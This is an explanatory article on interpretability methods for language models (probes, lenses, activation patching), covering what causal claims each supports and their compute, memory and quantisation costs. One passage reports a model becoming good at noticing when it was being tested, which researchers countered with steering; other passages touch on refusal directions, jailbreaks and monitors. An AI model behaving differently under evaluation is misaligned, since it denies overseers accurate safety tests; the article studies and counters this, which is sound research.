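# Probes, lenses and interventions in language models: what they cost and what they can establish

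## What are probes, lenses and interventions, and what kinds of claim can each support?

Probes, lenses and interventions are three families of methods in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how models arrive at their outputs. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a labelled property of the input from the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. A lens turns those numbers into a ranked list of words or word pieces. An intervention changes some of the numbers while the model is running, so that a researcher can see the effect on the output.

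Probing was the first of these methods to spread. In the late 2010s, researchers trained classifiers on the internal states of new large pretrained models, such as BERT and GPT-2, to find out what grammatical information those states contained. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that these studies seldom checked causally whether the models used that information. Interventions, which change internal states directly, began around 2017 and became popular after 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues proposed scoring neurons and attention heads by their effect on the output. The first widely used lens, the logit lens, also dates from 2020.

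### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. An example of what they do comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models that used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The right continuation is 8. The obvious way to get there is to infer that the animal is a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so it is a convenient thing to look for inside the model.

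The software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), here about eleven, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, a running vector that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. An activation is any vector that the model computes while processing an input. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next.

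Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from the attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at the position it is updating and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with the keys to get weights that sum to one, then uses them to mix "value" vectors, which it also computes from the stream. It adds the result to the stream at the position it is updating. On our prompt, the last position starts with little more than the identity of the word "is", so any information it later contains about legs and webs must have come through attention heads.

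Then comes the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result (these entries are the neurons) and multiplies the whole thing back down to its old size. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, describe MLP blocks as often doing factual recall, so one of them would be a natural place to look for the step from spider to eight. In symbols, leaving out some normalisation steps that rescale the vector,

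h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once that layer's attention heads have written to it. Since every layer only adds, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLP blocks have written along the way. That is why it makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most likely token on this prompt is "8".

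One run through all of this is a forward pass. A backward pass starts from a single number at the output, such as the logit for "8", and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to compute a gradient for every activation. Each gradient estimates how much the output would change if that activation changed slightly. Developers use backward passes to adjust the weights during training, while interpretability researchers use them without changing the weights.

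### The three families on the same prompt

To build a probe for "spider", a researcher collects prompts that imply a spider and prompts that imply other animals, labels them, runs each one through the model and saves the residual-stream vector h from a chosen layer and position. She then fits a classifier, usually a linear one, p = σ(w·h + b), where w and b are fitted and σ converts the result to a probability. If the classifier does well on prompts not used in fitting, she can apply it to the web prompt to estimate how probable "spider" is at that layer. Gurnee and colleagues used a simpler method for unspoken intermediate steps of this kind. For each intermediate step, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. The variety matters because a probe fitted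 only on prompts about webs might detect webs rather than spiders.

A lens needs no labels. The researcher takes the vector at an intermediate layer and treats it roughly as if it had come from the last layer. The logit lens multiplies this vector directly by the unembedding matrix, W_U h_ℓ, and ranks the vocabulary by score. Other lenses first apply a matrix fitted for that layer. Gurnee and colleagues introduced one of these, the Jacobian lens, whose matrix averages over a thousand prompts how small changes at the intermediate layer affect the final one. On the web prompt, "spider" appears in its readings at intermediate layers. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, puts a version of the same question to the open-weight model Qwen and lets visitors try the lens.

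In an intervention, the researcher changes the model's activations instead of only reading them. She can set a component's contribution to zero or to an average (ablation), add a vector that pushes the output in some direction (steering), or paste in the activation that the model computed on a different prompt (activation patching). Gurnee and colleagues made a more targeted change. They exchanged the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the residual stream at every position and left the rest of each vector as it was. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across fifty two-step factual prompts of this sort, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap made the replacement's answer the top one in 70 percent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap fails often enough that one successful example should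 not be treated as conclusive.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of the survey on mediators, write the quantity that such experiments measure as an indirect effect:

IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x).

x is the prompt, V the component, v the value it naturally takes on x, v′ the substitute, and m the quantity the researcher measures, such as the probability of "8". The "do" means that the experimenter set the value instead of letting the model compute it. The choice of v′ matters because zeroing a component and replacing its value with the one from another prompt are different experiments and can point to different components.

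Probes, lenses and interventions all require access that an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot does not have. A probe needs the model's activations, which a service that returns only text does not provide. A lens needs the activations and the unembedding matrix, an intervention needs a way to change the computation as it runs, and computing gradients requires the weights. Barez and colleagues note that black-box deployments often rule out such access. Researchers outside the companies therefore work mostly on models with downloadable weights, where the limits are computation, memory and labelled data.

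### The causal ladder

The spider probe and the swap experiment have different estimands, the statistical term for the quantity a study tries to estimate. The probe's estimand is how well a classifier of that type can predict "spider" from the activations. The swap experiment's estimand is how much the output changes when someone alters the activations. A precise estimate of one can leave the other unknown, so a researcher whose spider probe is right 99 percent of the time may still not know how much altering the activations would change the output.

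Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much confusion in interpretability comes from measuring one quantity and reporting another. They sort the questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association (do A and B go together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request.

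At the level of association, a researcher takes prompts that the model refused and prompts that it complied with, and tests whether the activations h at some layer predict refusal y (formally, p(y | h) ≠ p(y)). If they do, she can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but she can't yet conclude that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode something else that influences both the activation and the decision to refuse. Mueller and colleagues give a plausible example, in which a model might refuse because a request is toxic or because it mentions a demographic group that often came up in toxic text. The activations could predict refusal in either case.

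To intervene, she overwrites the activation with a chosen value h̃ and compares the new refusal rate, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the old one. A clear difference supports the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions she tested. Because she set the value herself, correlation with some other concept upstream can no longer explain the result. But she has not shown that this is *the* refusal mechanism, and she has no grounds to expect the same effect on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

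A counterfactual question concerns one case. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on a prompt, we can ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse it. A good answer supports a claim about that forward pass but provides little evidence about other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching on a single prompt does not fully answer counterfactual questions. For example, suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have produced if its layer-5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's method for such questions, one first infers the background factors behind the actual output from the actual run, then makes the change and works out the new output with those factors held fixed. Patching makes the change, but according to Joshi and colleagues it lacks the model of the causal variables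 that the rest of the procedure needs.

Counterfactual claims about vectors, however, can be tested directly. A transformer run without random sampling is deterministic, so an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one vector replaced and see what changes, which nobody can do with a patient in a drug trial. Claims about concepts are harder to test. The Colosseum activation probably contains information about ruins and amphitheatres as well as about Rome, so supposing that the model had placed the building in Rome is different from supposing that these few thousand numbers had been different. Joshi and colleagues list when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as an open question.

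### Four claims to keep apart

The ladder is a bit coarse for everyday use, because interventions can support two quite different claims. Four kinds of claim recur in this literature.

| Claim | What it takes to support it | On the spider prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | A probe or lens recovers it on inputs kept out of the fitting | "Spider" appears among the top lens readings at intermediate layers |
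| Changing this activation changes the output | The output shifts when the researcher overwrites the activation | Swapping spider for ant turns 8 into 6 |
| This component is necessary, or sufficient, for the behaviour | Necessary: the behaviour fails without it. Sufficient: supplying it brings the behaviour about | Removing "spider" would have to spoil the answer; inserting it into a prompt about another animal would have to produce 8 |
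| This is the mechanism | An account of the steps from input to output, with tests of the links and of rival accounts | How "spins webs" leads to spider, and spider to 8 |

A representation can be decodable without the model using it for a given task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude short passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and set it various tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task was. Swapping the lens's Spanish direction for its French one changed the answer when the model had to name the language, or name a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). When the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The test covered only eight passages, but the contrast was close to all-or-nothing. The model obviously used some information about the language to keep writing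 Spanish, but it did not depend on the direction that the lens had picked out.

Pasting in an activation can show that a component is sufficient for a behaviour, but not that it is necessary, because the model may have other routes to the same output. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe a successful patch as a sufficient "control handle" and recommend testing in both directions, by putting the component's normal activation into a run on an altered prompt to see whether the behaviour returns, and by corrupting it in a normal run to see whether the behaviour disappears. Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the model being in place. For example, the ant direction produces a 6 only because the rest of the prompt is still about the number of legs.

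Claims about mechanisms require the most evidence. Mueller and colleagues use "mechanism" as it is used in the study of causation, to mean a causal chain from input to output, and they point out that a list of influential components is not such a chain. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a set of components and the connections that carry information between them. The spider experiments provide limited evidence of a mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animal with swapping the answer itself, and found that the animal swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network. This is evidence that the animal comes before the number, and it makes it less likely that the spider direction worked only because it partly encoded "8". It does not show which heads and MLP blocks carry out the steps. Finding one account also does not rule out others. Barez and colleagues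 note that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only way a model represents refusal.

Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of the method with the rung suggested by the wording for 186 claims in 50 papers, and found that the wording went beyond the evidence in 47 to 54 percent of them. Typical cases were probing results reported with "encodes" and patching results reported as "the circuit". The figure should be treated with some caution because a language model did the initial coding with limited human checking, and the seven models that repeated it agreed only moderately. The scheme also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The figure measures how often the wording could mislead readers, and does not imply that half the findings are wrong.

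### Does the rung matter if the method works?

Not everyone thinks interpretability should aim for claims about mechanism. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said his team had given up on reverse-engineering models in full and now judges its work by success on proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for a safety goal. One of his examples was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at noticing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used steering to reduce this and make their safety tests more informative, and plain steering did better than more elaborate methods. The researchers needed only an intervention claim, that adding a vector changes behaviour, which they could check directly without knowing how the model recognised tests.

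Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if whatever produced it carries over to the real task. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into a large set of features, few of them active at once), which failed when the data changed. A pragmatist can answer that testing on different data revealed this failure, and that pragmatists would recommend such a test. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about situations that nobody can test in advance.

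How much evidence is enough depends on the use. Mueller and colleagues set different standards for explaining a behaviour, verifying a hypothesis about it, and locating something in order to edit it. For editing, they put task performance ahead of human understanding. Decodability is enough for a monitor that flags suspicious prompts, as long as the prompts resemble those used to build it. Barez and colleagues say that showing a model *lacks* a dangerous capability requires mechanistic analysis, since behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

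## How much computation, memory and data does each method need?

Almost all the computation in these methods goes into running the language model, so the easiest way to compare them is to count the runs. The counts below are for a model with the same dimensions as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 (the number of entries in each residual-stream vector), 32 attention heads per layer and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

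### The cost of one run

A forward pass uses nearly every parameter once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. For the 8-billion-parameter model used here, that is about 16 billion operations per token. A 100-token prompt therefore takes about 1.6 trillion operations, which is the unit of computation used below. Attention adds operations that grow with the square of the prompt's length, but at 100 tokens they are well under 1 percent of the total.

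The computation a backward pass needs depends on which gradients it calculates. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the technique of that name. That is right for training, which needs gradients for both the weights and the activations. Interpretability usually needs only the activation gradients, so researchers can freeze the weights and avoid about half the computation. *Anthropic's J-Lens* (2026), an engineer's study of the resources needed to run the Jacobian lens, measured a backward pass with frozen weights on GPT-2 medium. It used 0.95 times as many operations as a forward pass but took 1.3 times as long, because GPUs run backward passes less efficiently. The totals here count each backward pass as one forward pass.

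### Probes

A probe needs one forward pass for each labelled example. A researcher who only needs layer 16 of a 32-layer model can stop each pass there, which halves the computation. An ordinary CPU is enough to fit the classifier, because one gradient step over 10,000 examples, each a vector of length 4,096, takes about 160 million operations, a hundredth of what the model uses to process a single token.

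Storage depends on the number of activations kept. At 2 bytes per number, 10,000 last-token activations take up 82 MB for one layer and 2.6 GB for all 32 layers. Keeping every position of 100-token prompts at every layer would take 262 GB. Choosing which positions to keep before running anything, or saving an average over positions, avoids storing that much.

The number of labels needed varies a lot with the property. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the simplest linear method, in which the researcher subtracts the mean activation of one class from the mean of the other and uses the difference as a direction. Suppose she splits her examples in half and computes the direction twice. The cosine similarity of the two results (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) should come to about

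cos ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = n·s²,

where n is the number of examples per class and s is the separation of the classes, measured in standard deviations per dimension. For harmful against harmless requests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Varshney measured separations between 0.84 and 1.57, depending on the layer. At 1.57, about 31 examples per class are enough for a cosine of 0.95. A subtler property with a separation of 0.1 would need about 7,600 per class to be as stable. The formula covers only sampling noise, so it gives no protection against wrong labels, or against two classes that also differ in length or topic.

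### Lenses

The logit lens needs no fitting, but each reading multiplies a vector by the whole unembedding matrix, which takes 2 × 4,096 × 128,000, or about 1 billion, operations. Reading all 32 layers at one position takes 34 billion, roughly twice the model's own computation per token, so a full layer-by-position grid takes about as much computation as two extra forward passes. Reading only the last position of a 100-token prompt adds 2 percent to the computation of the forward pass. The full grid for that prompt holds about 820 MB of scores, so it makes sense to keep only the top ten tokens in each cell.

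Readings add proportionally more computation on small models, because the vocabulary is large compared with the rest of the model. *Anthropic's J-Lens* calculates that on GPT-2 medium, reading one layer at every token adds 17 percent to the computation needed to run the model, and reading all 24 layers adds the equivalent of about four forward passes. In monitoring, the researcher often knows which words she is looking for, so she can reduce the computation by preparing their directions in advance and taking a dot product with each. With 1,000 words and five layers, this adds less than 2 percent on GPT-2 medium and about 0.3 percent on our 8-billion-parameter model.

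The tuned lens has to be fitted. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give each layer its own matrix A and offset b and apply the unembedding to A·h + b. They fit A and b to make the resulting predictions match the model's final ones. On our model, A has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so the lens has 537 million parameters across 32 layers. The data needs no labels because the target is the model's own output.

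Belrose and colleagues trained their tuned lens for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens. For each token, the model runs once, every layer's prediction goes through the unembedding, and a gradient is backpropagated. The 32 predictions take more compute than running the model. Each token takes about as much compute as 5.3 forward passes, so the whole fit takes about 3.5 million of our 100-token units.

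The Jacobian lens also has one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix per layer, but the researcher computes it directly instead of training it. The pseudocode in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* runs each prompt forward once, then places a gradient of 1 on a single coordinate of the final residual stream, at every position, and backpropagates. Each backward pass gives one row of every earlier layer's matrix. Computing the complete matrices therefore takes 4,096 backward passes per prompt, or 4.1 million for the paper's 1,000 prompts. At 128 tokens per prompt, that equals about 5.2 million of our units.

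The companion code confirms the 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. According to its documentation, the backward pass takes most of the fitting time, and about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens. Using 100 prompts reduces the computation to 520,000 units, about a seventh of what the tuned lens needs. In Gurnee and colleagues' own tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, even a lens fitted on 10 prompts beat the logit and tuned lenses. Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), considers a 10-prompt fit doable even on frontier models. Fitting the lens therefore takes a lot of computation with the published recipe, but fairly little with the number of prompts most people need. Applying it takes only about 3 percent more computation than a logit-lens reading.

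*Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* reports a fit on a model of nearly the same shape as ours, with 1,000 prompts and nine source layers. The prompts were divided among four machines with four Nvidia GH200 GPUs each, and every machine took about 1 hour 14 minutes, for a total of about 20 GPU-hours. However, the software spread the model's layers across the four GPUs of each machine, which left each GPU idle most of the time, so a single GPU with enough memory might need not much more than five hours. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports a fit on GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, using one L4, a small data-centre GPU. A hundred prompts took 40 minutes, at 12 percent of the GPU's peak speed. At the same rate of operations per second, an 8-billion-parameter model would take about four weeks for 1,000 prompts and about seven hours for ten.

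A researcher can reduce the computation by starting at a later layer, because the gradient only has to travel back to the earliest layer she asks for. The layers after that one need no extra computation. If she only needs certain words, she can also skip the full matrix. *JLence*, a reproduction of the method on a Mac, computes the direction for a single word with one backward pass per batch of text, so 20 words over 100 prompts take 2,000 passes instead of 409,600. *JLence* also reads a single activation without any matrix, by shifting the residual stream slightly along the activation's direction, then the opposite way, and comparing the outputs. With a suitable step size, the error was about 0.5 to 2 percent.

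Another shortcut is to compute random mixtures of the 4,096 rows instead of each row separately. The Llama 3.1 8B lens in *jspace-lenses* used 32 random projections over 1,000 prompts, which would take 32,000 backward passes, 128 times fewer than computing every row. This adds noise to every entry of the matrix. Even with fresh projections for each prompt, the error is at least a third of the matrix's overall magnitude by a rough calculation, so it is worth comparing a few of the lens's readings with those from an exact fit.

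Fitted lenses and the logit lens rank single tokens, so a word like "photosynthesis" shows up only as a fragment. Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for whole words by averaging activations over passages that lead up to each word. This took a few hundred forward passes for each of about 12,700 words, or several million in total, which is about as many as the Jacobian lens needs.

### Patching and its approximations

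Activation patching needs one forward pass per activation tested for each pair of prompts. Testing all 1,024 attention heads of a model on 100 pairs takes 102,400 passes, plus 200 to record an unpatched run of each prompt. Storing the activations takes little memory, since the outputs of all the heads on a 100-token prompt come to about 26 MB.

A sweep of this size is practical, but the number of passes rises steeply with finer detail. Testing each head separately at each of 100 positions takes 10 million passes. Testing individual neurons this way is infeasible. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron-and-position combinations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

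Some of this work is avoidable. A patch at layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 19 unchanged, so software that stores their results can start from layer 20, which halves the computation on average. Nanda also suggests going from coarse to fine. For example, a researcher could patch each layer's attention output as a whole (3,200 passes for 100 pairs), then test the separate heads in only the six most influential layers (19,200 more). This takes about a fifth as many passes as the full sweep, although the researcher may miss a layer in which the effects of two important heads cancel out.

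Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. If a is an activation, m the quantity measured at the output, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run, the estimate is

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a.

Once the three passes are done, scoring each additional activation takes one subtraction and one dot product. A hundred pairs take about as much computation as 300 forward passes, however many heads or neurons the researcher scores. For GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda calculates that patching every head at every position would take 120,000 forward passes, while the approximation takes the equivalent of 4, which is 30,000 times less computation. He admits that the comparison is a bit unfair, because a sensible researcher wouldn't patch everything by brute force.

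The estimates can be wrong, and Kramár and colleagues offer two corrections. The first recomputes how attention weights would change, which takes less than two extra forward passes per pair. The second repeats the backward pass once for each layer, leaving that layer's contribution out of the gradient, so it adds 32 backward passes per pair on our model. With both corrections, 100 pairs require at most about 3,700 units, still 28 times less than patching every head.

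Counting forward passes can also understate how much computation a method needs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits from a single forward pass, without patching or a second prompt. But for every attention decision in the circuit, the method scores each earlier component along each of a head's main directions, then removes the top candidates one by one until the head stops attending. These steps run outside the model, so they don't add to the number of forward passes. The paper tests models of up to 2 billion parameters.

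### The costs side by side

The times in this table assume a GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations per second. The measured fits suggest rates of about 3 trillion on the L4 and 300 trillion on each GH200 machine, so the actual rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The human-time column is a rough estimate based on the work a person has to do for each method.

| Method | Example | Cost in forward passes | Computing time | Labels | Human time |
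|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 10,000 examples | 10,000 | 5 minutes | One per example | Days, mostly building and checking the dataset |
| Logit lens | 100 prompts, full grid | 300 | 10 seconds | None | Minutes to run, hours to read |
| Tuned lens (fitting) | 66 million tokens | 3.5 million | 31 hours | None | Hours of setup, then as for the logit lens |
| Jacobian lens (fitting) | 1,000 prompts | 5.2 million | 47 hours | None | Hours of setup, then as for the logit lens |
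| Jacobian lens (fitting) | 100 prompts | 520,000 | 5 hours | None | As above |
| Jacobian lens (fitting) | 10 prompts | 52,000 | 28 minutes | None | As above |
| Activation patching | 1,024 heads, 100 pairs | 102,400 | 55 minutes | Matched prompts with known answers | Days, mostly designing the pairs |
| Attribution patching | Same heads and pairs | 300 | 10 seconds | Same | Same, plus checking the top results by patching |
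| Attribution patching, both corrections | Same heads and pairs | Up to 3,700 | 2 minutes | Same | Same |
| Steering | Vector from 100 contrasting pairs, then 100 answers of 100 tokens | 400 | Minutes, since the model writes one token at a time | Two groups of prompts | Hours to days, mostly judging the answers |

The probe and both kinds of patching take much less computer time than researcher time. Switching from patching to attribution patching on 100 pairs saves 55 minutes of GPU time, which matters little if the researcher spent three days writing the pairs. The saving becomes important when she wants to test individual neurons or separate positions, or to use bigger models or thousands of pairs.

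Repeating a method across many models also takes a lot of computation, even when the models are small. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied 61 models that they had trained to show odd behaviours and another 96 that had learned such behaviours from a teacher model. The models had only about a billion parameters each. For steering and the lenses, they collected activation differences on 10,000 prompt-response pairs. They ran one method, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, on all 96 models in the second group, but had enough computing power to try steering and the lenses on only a selection of these. Random seeds, control tasks and comparison models also add runs, so an estimate based on a single run will be too low.

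### Memory, and what fits where

A method can require few operations and still not run because the model doesn't fit in memory. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, our model's weights take 16 GB. Methods that use only forward passes need little more memory than that on short prompts.

Gradients need more memory, because the software has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass. For this model, that takes roughly 5 MB per token, or 0.6 GB for a 128-token prompt. The Jacobian lens code computes several rows at once by copying the prompt, and eight copies take about 5 GB. Unless the weights are frozen, their gradients fill another 16 GB. Real use can be well above the estimate. On a Mac with 64 GB of memory, *JLence* ran a 9-billion-parameter model with 32-bit weights, which took about 34 GB. The stored results for 512 tokens did not fit in the remaining memory,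 so *JLence* cut the text to about 128 tokens.

A laptop is enough for training probes on saved activations and for most experiments on models of up to 1 or 2 billion parameters. Fitting lenses on a laptop is possible but slow. Festyve, in *jspace-lenses*, fitted a lens for a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model overnight on an Apple M4 laptop, using 40 prompts at about 9 minutes each. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, took about 11 hours to fit a lens for a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 prompts. *JLence* fitted a full set of matrices for a 7-billion-parameter model in only 13 minutes by averaging over very little text, which left some earlier layers noisy.

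Free online notebooks such as Google Colab typically offer a T4, a GPU with 16 GB of memory. At 16 bits, our model's weights would fill it completely, so the practical limit is around 3 or 4 billion parameters, which leaves some room for gradients. Publishable work is still possible with models of that size or smaller. Varshney's main results, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, take about three minutes to reproduce on a free T4.

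With 24 GB of memory, the 8-billion-parameter model fits at 16 bits and leaves 8 GB, which is enough for every method in the table with some care. Attribution patching works on prompts of a few hundred tokens, and a Jacobian lens fit can compute perhaps eight rows of the Jacobian at a time. The tuned lens leaves the least memory free, because its parameters, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages take 6.4 GB at 32 bits. Each layer's matrix has its own training target, so the researcher can reduce this by fitting a few layers at a time.

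An 80 GB card has ample memory for our model and can hold models of about 30 billion parameters at 16 bits. Nanda's replication of the Jacobian lens results used Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights take up 54 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB, which means using two such cards or compressing the weights.

Cloud companies rent GPUs by the hour, so the table's times can be converted into money. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, chosen for easy arithmetic, the full patching sweep would cost about $2, a 100-prompt Jacobian lens about $10 and the 1,000-prompt version about $95. Debugging on a rented GPU often costs more than the final run.

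### Do quantised weights change the findings?

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. At 8 bits our model shrinks to about 8 GB, and at 4 bits to a little over 4 GB, which fits comfortably on a free notebook. However, the compressed model may work differently inside than the original does.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions of several models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 4 percent, but it fell by 14 percent for the 4-bit Llama-2-7B on detecting toxic comments and by 17 percent for the 8-bit Phi-2 on judging film reviews. The share of neurons that never activate hardly changed. Singh and Sajjad also used gradients to count the neurons that contributed most to an answer. The first layer of Mistral-7B had 513 at 16 bits, 444 at 8 bits and 142 at 4 bits, while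 the total in Phi-2 rose from 966 to 1,104 at 4 bits. They found no drastic change that should discourage quantisation. That is a fair conclusion about overall performance, but the counts are more worrying for a researcher who wants to identify particular neurons. Even equal counts would not show that the same neurons had stayed important. Limited computation also restricted the test to three layers per model, and the gradient analysis to one of the five datasets.

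Varshney tested whether quantising a model changes a direction in its activations. He computed the "refusal direction" of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, at full precision and again on quantised copies. The cosine similarity with the original was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits, an angle of about 15 degrees. To check whether sampling noise could explain the 4-bit difference, he repeatedly split the 89 prompts per class in half and compared the directions from the two halves within the 4-bit model. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The 4-bit direction's similarity to the original was more than two standard deviations below that average, so he concluded that the direction had rotated. He detected no rotation at 8 bits but does not claim that this proves equivalence. He tested only one small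 model, with simulated quantisation, and it is unclear whether a 15-degree rotation matters for steering. He withheld his steering results because he had not validated the program that scored refusals.

Quantisation seems to affect probes less. Varshney cites a 2026 study by Evan Duan in which it barely changed how well probes ranked examples. But accuracy can fall even when the ranking is unaffected. In Varshney's constructed example, every score shifted by the same amount, so the ranking stayed perfect, but accuracy at the old cut-off fell from 73.5 to 55 percent, close to guessing. Choosing a new cut-off recovered 91 percent of the loss. He also cites Sahil Kadadekar, who found that some 4-bit models refused 12 to 68 percentage points less often although their general output quality held up.

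The safest approach is to treat the quantised model as a separate model. Findings made entirely on the 4-bit version are valid for that version, and the researcher can repeat the main result at 16 bits on a rented GPU before claiming anything about the original. Mixing the two is riskier, for example running a probe fitted at 16 bits on a 4-bit model without retesting it. If the 8-bit version fits in memory, the evidence favours it over the 4-bit one, although the Phi-2 result shows that 8-bit quantisation can also cause problems.

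### Remote machines and ready-made parts

Some open models are far too big for any of this hardware. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, needs about 810 GB at 16 bits. NNsight, a Python library, lets researchers write code that reads or overwrites activations and run it locally or remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an academic service in the United States, was built to run such code on large open models on its own GPUs and send back the values the researcher asked to save. Probing suits this arrangement well. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so 10,000 last-token activations from one layer take up only 328 MB, and the classifier can train on a laptop. A big patching sweep is less suited to a shared service, unless the code sends back only the final scores.

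Researchers often don't need to fit a Jacobian lens themselves. In 2026, Neuronpedia announced ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Researchers can download these and load them with the companion code. A lens for our model takes up about 1 GB at 16 bits, and downloading it saves between half an hour and two days of GPU time.

There is even more reason to download sparse autoencoders instead of training them, because one with 65,536 features at a single layer of our model has 537 million weights, as many as a tuned lens for all 32 layers. Neuronpedia's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a set for Qwen 3.5. However, sparse autoencoders aren't always worth even the small effort of trying them. Szablewski and colleagues found little valid signal from them on their billion-parameter models and left them out of the main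 results.

A ready-made lens may also work on a modified version of the model it was fitted on. Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens fitted on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. The lens did about as well as one fitted on Vicuna itself on chat data, and slightly worse on general web text. So a researcher studying a fine-tuned model can start with the base model's lens and fit a new one only if the readings look poor.

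Lenses from different sources can differ, so they need a check before one replaces another. When Festyve compared an independent implementation with Neuronpedia's lens for a very small model, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 across layers. A quick test is to run a prompt with a known intermediate step. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* used "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Its pilot lens, fitted on 100 prompts, gave Italy in the middle layers and the euro at layer 27. The test takes one forward pass and can catch a wrong layer number or a mismatched model before either spoils an experiment.

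## What does a successful probe show?

A high probe score is easy to get but hard to interpret. The activations may encode the property the researcher had in mind, or the probe may have memorised the answers or detected something correlated with the property. Even if the activations do encode the property, the model may not use it. Controls exist for most of these possibilities and usually take little extra computation.

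### Fitting and testing a probe

The researcher starts by choosing a layer and a token position. For a property of a whole prompt, the last token is a natural choice, because attention can bring information there from every earlier position. For a property of a single word, she would use that word's position. Saving activations from several layers takes no extra forward passes, so she can fit a separate probe to each layer and compare them.

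She then saves the activation h for each labelled example and fits a classifier, as with the spider probe. If the label y can take K values instead of two, a linear probe predicts

p(y | h) = softmax(W·h + b),

where W has one row for each value. Training adjusts W and b to make the average of −log p(y | h) as small as possible, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no property she can skip the training and use the difference between the class means, as Varshney did for refusal:

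u = mean(h | yes) − mean(h | no), with score u·h.

Any example that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a yes.

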